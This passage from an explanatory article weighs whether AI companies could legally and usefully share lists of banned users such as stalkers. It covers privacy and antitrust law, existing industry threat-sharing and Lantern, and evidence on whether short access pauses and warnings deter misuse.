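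Child abuse images are also much easier to verify than stalking. A second company can check an image's fingerprint against those of known illegal files, and no context makes such a file acceptable.

### Privacy and competition law

An AI company can legally share a banned person's name with another provider more easily than it can share the evidence. If the US law on stored communications covers chatbots, it lets a company give another company basic account details but generally not the contents of conversations. The second company would receive an accusation it could not check. EU law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data, and normally requires companies to tell the person that they are sharing it. It also limits what private companies may do with data about criminal offences, which could include an entry describing someone as a stalker.

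Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals not to serve a customer may be an illegal boycott. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let cement makers exchange information about contractors who cheated them, partly because each company remained free to decide what to do with it. A list that only warned providers would probably be safe for similar reasons. An agreement to exclude everyone on the list would be riskier, and a court might ask whether the providers had used it against a customer who was building a competing product.

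Who runs the list affects how well a person could contest an entry. Unlike gambling, chatbots have no licensing regulator that could run it. An industry group could run it, but its members would be supervising themselves. Lantern runs on software developed by Meta, one of its participants. If an AI list worked the same way, smaller AI companies might not want to depend on a competitor's system for decisions about their customers.

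HireRight's model keeps competitors apart, but the administrator would need more power than HireRight has. It should be able to see the evidence, hear from the excluded person and remove an entry from every provider's list at once. The easiest list to defend would contain only people whom a court, after a hearing, had ordered providers to exclude, and each entry would expire when the order did. That list would be short and would not help victims without a court order.

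### What AI companies share now

AI companies exchange some information about dangerous users. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement on sharing information about threats, whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared information about ways to get past safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and threats, which can include "potential threat actors". The group concentrates on risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In May 2026 it described the mechanisms for sharing information in this field as still at an early stage (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

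The companies can cooperate quickly when their own products are at risk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models by collecting large numbers of answers.

OpenAI has also joined Lantern. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported on November 16 that the company had begun exchanging signals. Lantern now has 35 participants, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*.

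None of these arrangements appears to be a list of banned people that other providers must refuse, and none covers stalking or harassment of adults. There is also little public pressure for such a list. On December 3, 21 US prosecutors wrote to AI companies about gun violence, asking for safeguards including human review of dangerous conversations and referrals to the police. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) mentions no request to share the names of banned users.

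### Does a delay help?

A ban might still help when other models are easy to find, because some people will not bother to look for one and others will calm down before they find one. OpenAI has begun to rely on short delays. When someone tries to find child abuse material, ChatGPT now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. OpenAI also said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and that it might temporarily pause an account after repeated cases. Bot Mutiny notes that the company gave no figures for chats ended or accounts paused.

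Some evidence for warnings comes from Pornhub, which between 2022 and 2023 showed British users a warning and a simple chatbot when they searched for terms associated with child abuse. Researchers at the University of Tasmania found that such searches declined over the period, and that most people who saw the warning once did not search for these terms again in the same session. The researchers could not see whether those people went to another website.

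The evidence on general chatbots concerns ordinary customers. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* describes usage data suggesting that many people stay with the first chatbot they try. Apptopia, which measures app use, compared the 30 days before and after people downloaded a second chatbot. In every pairing but one, people spent more time in the first chatbot after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

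These habits suggest that people do not readily give up a familiar chatbot, but everyone in the data could still use theirs. It is unclear whether a banned person would use chatbots less or switch to another one. A delay seems most likely to stop someone who acts on impulse, such as a man who wants to send an abusive letter after a phone call. It would do less to stop someone who has spent seven months producing reports about the same woman.

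OpenAI could test part of this by varying the length of its pauses and comparing how many people resume the same behaviour afterwards. It could publish the results in its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027. To find out how many users switched to Gemini or Claude during a pause, researchers would have to ask them or persuade the providers to compare anonymised records.
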